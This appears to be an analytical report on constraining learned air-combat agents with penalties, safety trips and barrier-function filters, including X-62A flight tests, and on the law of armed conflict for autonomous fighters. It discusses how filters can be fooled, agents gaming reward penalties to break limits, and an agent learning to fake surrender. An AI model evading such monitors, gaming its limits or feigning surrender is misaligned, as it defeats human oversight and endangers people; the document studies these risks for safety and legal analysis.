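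Designers also choose how much surprise they want. The team that connected its agents to VR-Forces hopes to find "imaginative trajectories that deviate from human expectations", while the designers of the three-policy agents restricted theirs to familiar tactics. In a one-on-one gunfight with published rules, the general tactic was mostly foreseeable to anyone who looked. It is much harder to predict how a determined enemy will beat an agent, and the Go results suggest that even a long search will miss some of the weaknesses that such an enemy could find.

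## How can a learned pilot be kept within limits?

Engineers can restrict an agent even if they can't predict what it will do. One method is runtime assurance, in which a separate monitor overrides or adjusts the agent's commands before they break a safety limit. To keep a jet above 10,000 feet, the monitor only has to work out where the jet could be in the next few seconds, whatever tactic the agent is using. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that such a monitor is generally simpler to check than the controller it supervises, because the monitor doesn't have to be good at the task. The alternative is to test the agent itself until the record is convincing, which might take hundreds of billions of hours, according to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022).

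### Penalties in the reward

A penalty in the reward is the weakest kind of limit because it discourages violations without preventing them. An agent can still break the limit if doing so earns more points than the penalty takes away. PHANG-MAN lost points for flying too low, but some versions still went through the hard deck in a few test fights.

Suppose a win earns 1 point, and diving close to the hard deck raises an agent's chance of winning from 60 to 65 percent but takes it through the deck in one fight out of 100. If the penalty for going through the deck is 4 points, the dive gains an average of 0.05 points from extra wins and loses 0.04 to penalties, so training favors it. If the penalty is 6 points, training favors staying higher. To set the penalty correctly, the designer would have to know these odds in advance, and they change with every opponent.

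Some methods limit the average amount of violation instead of penalizing each violation. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, point out that a limit on the average still allows rare catastrophic failures. An agent may also stay within its limit against the opponents it trained with but exceed it against a new one.

That last objection comes from *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested these methods in a contest between four-legged robots. Each robot tried to reach the other's end of a small field, and lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. In simulation, agents trained with a penalty avoided violations in 76 percent of games, and those trained with a cap did so in 65 to 69 percent.

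The team then tested real robots against a person. In ten attacking trials, the robot trained with a penalty stayed safe three times, while one of the capped robots, trained with a strict limit on average cost, never did. When that capped robot defended, it had no violations in ten trials, but it also never stopped the person from scoring.

### Limits on commands and safety trips

An agent can't trade away a limit that separate software enforces on its commands. The software sits between the agent and the flight controls and replaces any command outside a set range with the nearest one inside it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this method on the X-62A, in which the software limited the commanded load to between 0.2 and 4 g while a pilot pulled hard on the stick. The measured load still went a fraction over 4 g, because the real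 jet responded in a more complicated way than the team's model of it. A slightly lower limit on the command would have left room for this.

Such a limit works for quantities that a command controls almost directly, like g, but it doesn't protect altitude. A jet in a 30-degree dive at 400 knots loses about 340 feet every second, and it can fly into the ground even if every command stays within the allowed range.

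The X-62A's safety trips monitor the aircraft as well as its controls. According to The Air Current, the system checks more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches a limit, the system disconnects the agent, steadies the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. Hobbs and colleagues say such a system may monitor variables including airspeed, g, roll rate, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the position and speed of the control surfaces. The limits are tighter than what the F-16 can handle, which gives the pilot room to recover. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better".

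Because of the trips, the team from AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, could fly an updated agent within hours. Normally, a change to flight-control software requires new evidence that the software is safe. On the X-62A, the case for safety rests on the trips, which engineers proved in the late 1990s and didn't change when they upgraded the jet for learned agents. Retraining an agent doesn't affect that case. Gray said the team rated all of these tests "low risk", meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

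James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, said in Prince's *The AI Test Force* that such protection was needed because learned algorithms are hard for people to scrutinize and might respond differently to the same request on two occasions.

A safety trip ends the test, and someone has to take over the aircraft. An uncrewed aircraft in combat has no safety pilot, and dropping out of the fight could be as dangerous as whatever set off the trip. The trips also monitor the jet's own condition, not its distance from other aircraft, so the safety pilot has to watch for collisions during test flights.

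### The familiar case: avoiding the ground

A backup controller can take over without a pilot. Many F-16s already have one, the automatic ground collision avoidance system. It compares the jet's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, even if the pilot is unconscious, and then returns control. Singletary and colleagues note that flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 deaths, and that hard turns make it more likely because pilots can pass out or lose their bearings.

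The US Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel's F-16s will also get it soon.

The system doesn't depend on why the pilot hasn't pulled up, so it would work equally well for a learned agent. Its designers also required that the recovery not harm the pilot or the aircraft, which rules out acting so late that only a violent maneuver would help. If it acts too early, it interrupts pilots who are flying low on purpose.

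This design, which engineers call a simplex or switching design, gives full control to either the pilot or the backup. It suits a rare emergency but is a poor fit for a dogfighting agent that might spend much of a fight close to a limit, since each switch would interrupt what the agent was doing.

### Filters that act only near a limit

A filter makes smaller corrections. Many filters use a control barrier function, in which the engineer expresses the limit as a safety function *h* that is positive within the limit, zero at it and negative beyond it. For an altitude floor, *h* is the altitude minus the floor. The filter restricts how fast *h* may fall, more tightly as *h* approaches zero. For example, it might let a jet descend each second by at most a tenth of its height above the floor, which is 100 feet per second at 1,000 feet above the floor and 10 feet per second at 100 feet. If the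 agent's command would break this rule, the filter substitutes the closest command that wouldn't.

Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, built such a filter to keep a simulated aircraft away from another aircraft and inside a geofence, a boundary on a map. Their guarantee doesn't account for how hard an aircraft can turn or accelerate, so it doesn't hold if the filter commands a turn the aircraft can't make. They tuned the filter to keep its commands reasonable in simulation.

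Guardrails, the system that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A, keeps a learned pilot within limits by relying on a backup maneuver that the jet can fly. Many times during a flight, it uses a simplified model of the aircraft to simulate what would happen if the jet started the backup maneuver now, and records the smallest value that a safety function *h* would reach along the way. It also checks that the maneuver would end in a condition the jet can hold safely. The smaller of the two results is a second safety function, *h*ᵢ. The safe set is the set of situations from which the backup still works, and the jet is in it as long as *h*ᵢ is zero or more.

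The system then mixes the agent's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × agent's command + λ × backup's command

The blend λ is *e* to the power of −β*h*ᵢ, where the designer chooses β. It is almost 0 far from the limit, which leaves the agent in control, and 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup has full control.

Suppose the floor is at 10,000 feet and a jet is descending at 300 feet per second. In this simplified example, the backup is a 4 g pull with the wings level. One g of that cancels gravity, so the jet accelerates upward at about 3 g, or roughly 100 feet per second every second. It levels off after 3 seconds, having lost 450 feet. The agent keeps commanding 1 g, which keeps the jet descending at about the same rate, and β is 0.005 per foot.

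| Altitude (feet) | *h*: height above the floor | *h*ᵢ: height left after the backup | λ | Command sent to the jet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,450 | 1,450 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0 g |
| 10,950 | 950 | 500 | 0.08 | 1.2 g |
| 10,650 | 650 | 200 | 0.37 | 2.1 g |
| 10,450 | 450 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.0 g |

Each row assumes the jet is still descending at 300 feet per second. In flight, the extra pull would slow the descent, so the jet would usually not reach the last row.

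In this example, a monitor that only compared the altitude *h* with the floor would act too late. At 10,300 feet, the jet is still 300 feet above the floor, but with a 4 g pull it would bottom out at 9,850 feet.

The safe set consists of the positions from which the backup works. If the backup works from the jet's current position, it also works from every later point along the backup's path. At the edge of the set, the jet flies only the backup, so it can't leave. This proof holds whatever the agent commands, provided that the aircraft starts inside the set and behaves like the model.

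A larger β leaves the agent free for longer but makes the correction more abrupt. Doubling β in the example would cut λ at 10,950 feet from 8 percent to less than 1 percent.

The X-62A's backup maneuver was a level half-turn, which keeps the jet away from a geofence without changing its altitude. At 400 knots and a 60-degree bank, the turn's radius is about 8,200 feet, so a jet flying straight at the fence has to start turning more than a mile away.

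### The X-62A flights of September 2024

Between September 9 and 20, 2024, the Test Pilot School ran 14 tests of Guardrails over five X-62A flights. The system supervised a human pilot, who was told in many of the tests to try to break the limits. In one altitude test, the pilot pushed against a floor of 18,700 feet and then a ceiling of 22,700 feet. In a geofence test, the pilot kept trying to roll toward the boundary for about 25 seconds while Guardrails held the jet parallel to it. The longest test described lasted ten minutes and combined a floor, a geofence and a g limit.

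Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests. The altitude and geofence limits held, and the only violations were the small overshoots in g. As far as the team knows, these were the first flights of a control barrier function filter on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Singletary runs 3Laws, which develops this type of safety software, so he has an interest in the result.

In flight, when the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, the jet bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The guardrails also started correcting the pilot quite far above the altitude floor, which would leave a dogfighting agent less room to maneuver. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly, and the system did not limit the loss.

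Fourteen successes out of 14 is weak evidence by itself, because it is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19 percent, by the same reasoning that gave 13 percent for the X-62A's 21 dogfighting flights. Most of the confidence has to come from the proof, and the flights are better seen as a check on the aircraft model the proof assumes.

That model treats the jet as a point, ignores wind and assumes the wing always meets the air at zero angle. The last assumption is never quite true and is least accurate in a hard turn. The team argues that filters built on simplified models have worked well on drones and walking robots. But the September flights were limited to 4 g, and a 9 g dogfight would depart much further from the model's assumptions.

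The flights didn't involve a learned agent either. The proof covers commands from any source, and a pilot trying to break the limits is a harder test than one who isn't. But an agent could send rapid sequences of commands that no human would produce. Training could also reveal combinations of commands for which the model is wrong, as adversaries found the rings of stones that KataGo misjudged. A natural next test would be to train an agent in a detailed simulator solely to break through the filter.

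### What can go wrong around the filter

A filter is one part of a system that also includes sensors, radios and people. Hobbs and colleagues studied such a system before anyone built it, using an imagined flight test called Have Leash. In the test, a learned controller flies a jet into formation beside a crewed aircraft, with a filter to prevent collisions and keep the jet inside a geofence. For each signal in the system, they considered what would happen if it were wrong or missing, came too early or too late, or lasted too long. They wrote requirements to prevent any resulting harm.

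The design has three layers of protection: the filter, the automatic safety trips and the safety pilot. Their limits have to be nested, because if the filter allows maneuvers that set off the trips, the trips will keep ending the test before the filter has done anything useful. The team did not specify how much margin to leave between the layers.

Many of the problems Hobbs and colleagues found were outside the filter's mathematics. The filter needs the other aircraft's position, which arrives by radio and may be wrong, late or missing. The researchers therefore want both aircraft to check that the reported values are plausible, and a contingency plan for when they aren't, though they admit that writing those plans is a substantial job. The jet also has to start far enough from the geofence and the other aircraft, because no filter can keep it within limits once a violation is unavoidable.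 The researchers propose checking the starting position before sending new limits to the filter.

If the filter fails, it should report the fault and control should pass automatically to the human pilot. The human pilot also always has to know whether the filter is on, off, intervening or broken.

The safety filter left out some rules, which the team calls soft constraints. These include staying out of the other aircraft's jet wash and staying low enough for the safety pilot to see that aircraft. Brief violations may be harmless, so the plan was to train the agent to follow these rules and leave enforcement to the pilot. The requirements include telling the pilot that the filter doesn't enforce them, because a pilot might otherwise reasonably assume that it does.

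Have Leash was also an easier case than a dogfight. The analysis assumes daylight, good weather, no hostile aircraft, and a lead pilot whose job is to fly predictably, whereas an opponent in a dogfight tries to be unpredictable.

### Do agents learn to lean on a filter?

If a filter always stops an agent from breaking a limit, the agent has less reason to learn to stay within the limit on its own. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested this by training 880 agents on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two and in three dimensions. They then tested the agents with the filter on and off, since an agent that depends on the filter should do much worse without it.

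The table shows agents trained with proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that Heron settled on for Falco. The filter simulated a backup maneuver, as Guardrails does, but switched to it completely. In half the rows, an agent lost points during training whenever the filter intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
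| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes come to depend on the filter. This happened clearly in two-dimensional docking and not at all with the pendulum. Even among agents trained with the same setup, differing only in the random numbers used in training, some became dependent and others didn't. The penalty made dependence less likely but didn't eliminate it. Dependence was also less common with soft actor-critic, the other type of algorithm they tried, which Lockheed used for PHANG-MAN.

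When the team tested all the agents without a filter, those trained with plain penalties and no filter were consistently among the best. This seems to contradict Wu's results, in which penalties worked badly. The results probably differ because a docking spacecraft has no opponent. A penalty can teach an agent to avoid the kinds of danger it meets in training, but a robot facing a clever opponent keeps meeting new kinds.

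Wu and colleagues also added a filter to agents that had trained without one. In the version of the game with equal roles, the agents broke fewer rules but won only slightly more often, because they kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept interrupting them. In the attack-and-defense version, adding the filter cut the win rate of the best of these agents from 68 to 46 percent. Agents that had trained with the filter had learned tactics that rarely set it off, and they won 77 and 78 percent of their games in the two versions.

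Oh and colleagues proved a related result for a single agent. If the filter is perfect, meaning that it blocks every unsafe action and no safe one, an agent that trains and operates with it can eventually do as well as the best safe agent. Wu's filter was partly learned and far from perfect, since the agents that trained with it still broke a rule in 10 to 12 percent of simulated games.

Relying on a filter can even be useful. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained agents to choose both their commands and how long to wait between them. The agents could wait longer with a filter in place, and a reward for stability could not replace the filter.

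The agent and its filter work as one system, so testing them together reveals little about the agent alone. This matters in air combat whenever the filter changes. An air force might train an agent with a 500-foot minimum distance and remove the limit in wartime, or battle damage might knock out a sensor that the filter needs. An agent that had learned to rely on the filter could then fail in ways that no earlier flight had shown. Testers can check for this reliance by switching the filter off in simulation and by counting how often it intervenes when it is on. The published accounts of the X-62A dogfights don't report either result.

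### Which rules a filter can enforce

The rule against coming within 500 feet is easy to write as a safety function, where *h* is the distance between the aircraft minus 500 feet. More complicated rules can also be written this way if every part is measurable. Hobbs and colleagues wrote one that applies only when the jets are within 500 feet of each other. It requires the following jet to stay behind the other's wings, with its nose at least 50 feet behind the other's tail. The ban on gun attacks from within 45 degrees of the target's nose could take the same form.

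A filter enforcing the 500-foot rule would have ruled out Falco's winning attack. Suppose two jets are on a collision course, closing at 800 knots, and the opponent doesn't turn. Even an instant 9 g turn needs about 1.9 seconds to move a jet 500 feet sideways, and the jets close about 2,500 feet in that time. The filter would have to turn Falco away at a range of at least 2,500 feet. Before that point, Falco could have done at most about 4 percent of the damage needed for a kill under the AlphaDogfight damage rule. This calculation requires no knowledge of how Falco's network worked.

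Keeping an agent 500 feet from its opponent is harder to guarantee when the opponent is trying to get closer. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how hard the opponent can turn, and a filter that assumes the worst has to act earlier. An enemy who worked out the rule could charge at the agent and make the filter turn it away, perhaps into a position where the enemy can shoot. Wu's team needed a rule for which of its robots was at fault in a collision, and blamed whichever was closing faster. Their proof that a filtered agent can't be exploited assumes that the opponent also plays safely. Their trained agents held up fairly well against reckless opponents in simulation, but a collision is less dangerous for a robot on a small field than for a pilot.

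The filter also needs to measure the distance, and in combat it would not have the data link used in the 2023 dogfights. With an infrared sensor like the one in HAVE HEAT, it would need a wide margin for error.

An agent can stay within its limits and still use poor or unpredictable tactics. PHANG-MAN's habit of breaking off at 800 feet violated no safety rule, so a safety filter would never have stopped it.

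Other rules, such as one against attacking a pilot who has bailed out or is trying to surrender, depend on facts that the aircraft's instruments don't measure. The backup maneuver is simple, because the agent only has to hold its fire, but *h* is hard to compute. Altitude and distance change smoothly, so a filter can act before the aircraft reaches a limit, but a pilot can go from fighting to bailing out in a second. There is also no agreed signal for surrender in a dogfight that a sensor could detect. Engineers could train a network to recognize these situations, but the limit would then be only as reliable as the network, which would itself need testing against rare and confusing cases. For example, a damaged jet that stops shooting and turns for home might be flown by a pilot who has given up or by one who intends to come back.

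## When does an unforeseen maneuver matter in law?

Under international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, a damaged fighter that turns for home is usually still a lawful target, because retreating isn't surrendering. IHL didn't apply to the AlphaDogfight Trials or the X-62A flights, because neither was part of an armed conflict, but it would apply to an agent with a loaded gun in a real conflict.

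Most rules in the law of armed conflict concern who or what an attack harms, and very few concern how an aircraft moves. Whether anyone foresaw a maneuver therefore does not by itself determine whether it is lawful.

### The rules

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it, but most of the rules below are also customary law, which binds every state. The Protocol's rules on attacks mainly protect civilians on land, and no treaty in force sets out general rules for combat between aircraft.

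Lawyers therefore also rely on manuals. In HPCR's *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009), experts convened by a Harvard University program restate existing law. The US Air Force published a pamphlet, *International Law The Conduct of Armed Conflict and Air Operations*, in 1976. Neither document binds a state by itself.

| Subject | Rule | Protocol I | HPCR manual |
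|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants, military objectives and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting | Articles 48, 51, 52 | Rules 10–11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons and attacks | Don't use a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires | Article 51(4) | Rules 5, 13 |
| Proportionality | Don't attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage | Articles 51(5)(b), 57 | Rule 14 |
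| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Article 57 | Rules 30–40 |
| People out of the fight | Don't attack anyone who has clearly surrendered or whom wounds have made helpless | Articles 40–41 | Rules 15, 125–129 |
| Parachutists | Don't attack a person who is parachuting from an aircraft in distress | Article 42 | Rule 132 |
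| Perfidy | Don't kill or injure an enemy by faking a protected status, such as surrender | Article 37 | Rules 111–114 |
| Neutrality | Don't fly military aircraft into neutral airspace or fight there | Not covered (older law) | Rules 166–172 |

The proportionality rule depends on foresight, because the Protocol prohibits attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm. The ban on entering neutral airspace has no such wording, so an aircraft that crosses the border breaks it whatever its commander expected.

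### Expected by whom, and when?

A reviewer must consider a weapon's normal or expected use before a state adopts it, and a commander must consider the particular place, enemy and moment before an attack. If a reviewer approves an agent for fights over open sea and a commander then sends it to fight over a city, the attack may be unlawful even though the weapon is still lawful.

Courts judge commanders by what they could know at the time. In 1944 Lothar Rendulic, a German general retreating through northern Norway, ordered his troops to devastate the region because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948 because he could honestly have believed the destruction was necessary.

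Later judges required commanders' decisions to be reasonable as well as honest. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried a Bosnian Serb general over the siege of Sarajevo. Its summary of the trial judgment, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), bases the test on what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. The judges noted that the rule refers to expected rather than actual harm, and they cited Germany's statement that nobody should judge such decisions by hindsight. Although about half of the victims in one shelling incident were soldiers, the judges found the attack disproportionate because its planners must have expected excessive civilian harm.

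Lawyers usually call this the "reasonable military commander" test. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY's prosecutor did much to establish the phrase. The committee thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh civilian deaths against military gains differently, and it chose the commander's point of view.

An engineer could derive Falco's tactics from the simulator's damage formula. A reasonable commander can't be expected to do that, but could ask the engineers or watch a few dozen fights. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that people planning attacks must do everything feasible to obtain the information they need. Under that standard, a commander who never asked how an agent fights can't easily claim surprise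 as a defense.

The commander also needs to predict only what the agent will shoot at, where its rounds will go, how far the fight may drift and when the agent will stop firing. Falco's exact stick movements make no legal difference.

It is less clear how long the commander's duty to look ahead lasts, because lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC thinks it begins when a person activates the weapon. On that view, the person has to consider every strike the weapon might make until it stops, and any reasonably foreseeable changes along the way. If a pilot in another cockpit supervises the agent, as DARPA plans, the pilot also has to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

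### A head-on pass and a near-collision

Suppose an agent opens a real fight as Falco did, flying straight at an enemy fighter and firing nose to nose. According to the US Air Force pamphlet, a military may attack enemy military aircraft anywhere outside neutral jurisdiction, using any method or weapon that no other rule prohibits. The HPCR manual treats all enemy military aircraft as military objectives, except medical aircraft and those the two sides have agreed to protect. Neither document sets a minimum distance or a permitted angle for an attack.

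Peacetime training rules forbid the head-on attack, but an air force sets those rules for its own pilots, and breaking them doesn't violate any duty to the enemy. The attack is therefore lawful, and it would still be lawful if it had surprised everyone at Heron.

But the manual requires all feasible precautions to verify that an aircraft is a military objective before attacking it. The evidence can include a visual check, replies over the radio, radar and infrared signatures, identification codes, and the aircraft's speed and flight path. A head-on pass lasts only about two seconds, so the identification has to come before it. The danger would be an agent that switched to a different aircraft in the middle of a fight.

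Falco's near misses are no more of a legal problem than its shots. According to the US Air Force pamphlet, even ramming is not prohibited, including by suicide squadrons. Since an air force may ram an enemy fighter, it may also fly within 100 feet of one.

A near-collision with anything else is more serious. Parties to a conflict must take constant care to spare civilians, including the passengers of an airliner passing near a dogfight. Close passes are also riskier in peacetime, when IHL doesn't apply but military aircraft still meet. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane it was shadowing near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. An agent that had learned to pass within 100 feet of its opponents could cause a crisis like this without breaking any rule in the table above.

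### Stray rounds and debris over a town

An F-16's gun fires about 100 rounds a second, so a two-second pass fires about 200 rounds. Falco could not have learned to account for where the missed rounds land, because its simulator did not model bullets or towns.

If rounds fired at a fighter kill people in a town below, the attack was still aimed at the fighter. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the crime of attacking civilians requires intent to hit them. Case Matrix Network, which collects guidance on proving such crimes, lists evidence that could rule out a stray or ricocheting bullet, such as the absence of fighting or military objects nearby. In a dogfight over a town, both the fighting and the military aircraft would be directly overhead.

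The questions are therefore whether a reasonable commander would have expected excessive civilian harm, and whether feasible precautions would have reduced it. Suppose that simulations show an agent firing rounds into a town in one fight out of 200, killing two people on average when it does. That is an expected 0.01 deaths per fight, which few commanders would call excessive if the fight was likely to destroy an enemy fighter. But over 100 such fights, the chance that the agent fires into a town at least once is about 39 percent. The air force that ordered all 100 could not fairly say that the deaths were unlikely, even though the commander of any one fight could.

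The Protocol sets no threshold for how likely harm must be before it counts as expected. The ICRC includes all reasonably foreseeable harm, direct and indirect, in the calculation. Harm known to occur in one of every 200 fights is foreseeable in that sense, even though nobody can predict which fight. The issue is unusually practical for learned agents because engineers can estimate such rates in simulation before anyone fires a shot, provided that the simulator models the gun and the ground.

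Anyone who knows the rate will find it hard to ignore ways of reducing it. A geofence filter like the one flown on the X-62A could keep the agent's jet far enough from the town to allow for the distance a round can travel. Software could also block the trigger whenever the line of fire leads toward the town, similar to the rule on "clear avenues of fire" in the 2023 dogfights. The ICRC adds that such features don't by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions. The commander may also have to, if feasible, use another weapon or wait until the fight has moved elsewhere.

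Debris is harder to avoid. A fighter shot down over a town falls on it whether an agent or a pilot fired. The legal problem here is mostly the decision to fight over a town, and the agent's unusual tactics add little to it.

### Pursuit into neutral airspace

According to the HPCR manual, if the agent chases an enemy fighter into a neutral country, the agent's state breaks the law of neutrality as soon as the agent's aircraft crosses the border, and again if the agent shoots. There are exceptions for certain straits and sea lanes, and a neutral state may let an aircraft in distress land.

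The manual also allows some force against an enemy that uses neutral airspace, but only if the violation is serious and there is no feasible and timely alternative. Someone would have to judge whether the neutral state could deal with the intruder in time. That judgment is political as well as legal, and it is a poor one to leave to a dogfighting agent.

The border is also easy to cross by accident. IIHL's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* includes in neutral airspace the air above a neutral state's territorial waters, which usually extend 12 nautical miles from the coast. A jet at 400 knots covers that distance in under two minutes, while each fight in the AlphaDogfight Trials could last five.

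This violation should be easy to foresee. An agent that is rewarded for staying on its opponent's tail, and trained in a simulator without borders, will follow the opponent across a real border. The violation is also among the easiest to prevent, since a geofence filter can keep the jet from crossing. The filter must account for rounds that cross the border after the jet has turned away, because the ban on attacking aircraft in neutral airspace applies wherever the shot was fired from.

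### An opponent who is disabled or surrendering

The law protects people who are out of the fight, but damage alone doesn't protect an aircraft. According to the US Air Force pamphlet, pilots often pursue disabled aircraft until they are destroyed because they can't verify the aircraft's condition or enforce a surrender. A damaged jet may still be able to shoot, and its air force could repair it. But if an aircraft is clearly out of the fight, destroying it brings no military advantage, and the attackers should break off so that the crew can get out.

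Under the HPCR manual, aircrews who wish to surrender must communicate that intention clearly, commit no further hostile acts and not try to evade capture. The manual suggests using a common radio channel, such as a distress frequency, and says a crew may sometimes have to parachute out to show their intent. Pilots have surrendered in the air, but rarely.

An agent trained like Falco would be badly prepared for an opponent who was crippled, surrendering or hanging from a parachute, because it never met one in training. Its simulated opponents were either still in the fight, however little health they had left, or destroyed, and training rewarded it for firing until their health reached zero.

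Falco also had no radio. An agent like it could not receive an enemy pilot's offer to surrender on the distress frequency. The agent's side might argue that it never received a clear offer. That defense is reasonable for a human pilot who didn't hear the call over the noise of a fight, but much weaker for an air force that built an aircraft with no way to receive it. At a minimum, a person supervising the agent would have to monitor the channel and be able to stop the firing.

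A round from an F-16's gun takes about a second to cover 3,000 feet, so an agent may hit a pilot who ejected just after it fired. That is a misfortune rather than a violation, and it also happens when human pilots fire. Firing a new burst at the parachute would be a violation, because Article 42 prohibits making the person under it the object of attack. An ejection during an attack is foreseeable, since pilots regularly eject from aircraft that have been hit.

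An agent might also learn to exploit its opponent's restraint. If its training opponents held their fire whenever an aircraft appeared to surrender, appearing to surrender would help it survive and shoot again. No published agent has done this, and the AlphaDogfight agents' opponents showed no such restraint.

A pilot who faked a surrender to get a shot would be committing perfidy. It's not clear that the agent would be, because the ban requires an intent to betray the enemy's trust, which neither the agent nor its designers may have had. False distress signals are a clearer case, because the HPCR manual prohibits them whether or not they are perfidious. Pretending to be damaged is harder to classify, but it may be an ordinary trick, since a damaged aircraft can remain a lawful target and the enemy has no general duty to spare it.

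### Should unpredictability itself be unlawful?

The ICRC would deal with many of these problems earlier, by keeping unpredictable autonomous weapons out of war. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. Users of such a weapon don't choose the exact target, time or place, so they can comply with IHL only by judging in advance every strike the weapon might make. If nobody can understand, predict or explain what it will do, that judgment is impossible, and using the weapon is "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC concludes that such a weapon is indiscriminate by nature under existing law, and it wants this stated expressly in a new treaty.

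The ICRC is particularly worried about weapons that can go on learning after an attack has begun, and about swarms with emergent behavior, whose performance people can know only as probabilities. Falco's settings were fixed during the final, so it was not such a case. But the ICRC's reasons for concern apply in part to any large neural network.

Other lawyers see no need for a separate test of predictability. Pattyn (2025), a military lawyer, points out in *The Manual on International Law applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* that HPCR's manual doesn't mention autonomous weapons or AI. He describes it as "technology-neutral", with general principles covering whatever its rules don't address. Under those principles, a weapon has to be capable of hitting a specific lawful target, and its user has to be able to limit its effects. No rule requires anyone to explain how the weapon chose its path.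 Human pilots also improvise, and their commanders can't know what they are thinking, yet pilots aren't considered indiscriminate weapons.

The comparison with pilots has a serious weakness, because an improvising pilot also applies the law during the fight, and can notice a parachute, hear a surrender or decide that the town is too close. A pilot who fires anyway can be put on trial. An agent makes these judgments only if someone has built them in, and it can't be put on trial, so the user needs to know more about it in advance than about a trained officer. An agent's mistakes can also repeat, because every aircraft with the same policy may react the same way to the same situation.

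The strongest objection to the ICRC's position is that predictability comes in degrees and depends on what one is trying to predict. Armies can predict where an artillery shell will land only as a probability, and they use artillery lawfully by allowing for its spread. An agent that has flown millions of simulated fights might be statistically more predictable than a new pilot. The ICRC's own proposal refers to effects that people can't "sufficiently" understand and predict, which leaves room to argue about how much is enough.

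For dogfighting agents, this argument is fairly persuasive over an empty sea, where only military aircraft are nearby. The agent's maneuvers may surprise everyone, but the possible victims are all lawful targets until someone surrenders or bails out. The argument is much less persuasive near a city or an airway, where an enemy who found a weakness like KataGo's trouble with rings of stones might be able to lure the agent across a border or make it fire toward an airliner, even if it had done well in tests.

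The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon also excludes systems whose only autonomy is in navigation or in locking on to a target that a person has already defined. An agent that attacked only the fighter its pilot had chosen, as under DARPA's plan for ACE, might therefore not count as an autonomous weapon, even if it maneuvered in unexpected ways. It would count if it could also choose its next opponent.

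Even among weapons that do count, the ICRC would ban only those that are unpredictable or that target people directly. It would limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, which it says include fighter jets, and would require human supervision, an absence of civilians, and limits on area, duration and scale. The ICRC classes a crewed fighter as an object, even though shooting at it will often kill the pilot. A well-understood dogfighting agent used over the open sea could probably meet all these conditions.

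### Who answers for an act that nobody foresaw?

A person is rarely guilty of a war crime they did not foresee. The ICTY held that attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attack is "wilful", which includes recklessness but not negligence. To convict someone of a disproportionate attack, a prosecutor must prove that the attacker knew the circumstances that made excessive casualties likely. The Rome Statute is generally stricter, and normally requires that the person meant to cause the harm or knew that it would happen in the ordinary course of events.

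Suppose an engineer forgot to include civilian aircraft in an agent's simulator, and the agent later shot one down. The engineer was careless, which isn't enough for a conviction at either the ICTY or the ICC. A commander who had read test reports of the agent firing at airliners, and sent it to fight beside a busy airway anyway, could well be reckless by the ICTY's standard. Convicting that commander under the Rome Statute might still be difficult if the agent had made the mistake in only one of 50 tests.

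Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. This doctrine doesn't fit an agent well, because an agent can't commit a crime for the commander to prevent or punish. The commander would answer only for their own decision to use the agent.

States are responsible more often. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and it may have to pay compensation for violations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. Under those rules, a state can be responsible for a violation it didn't intend, unless the rule it broke requires intent.

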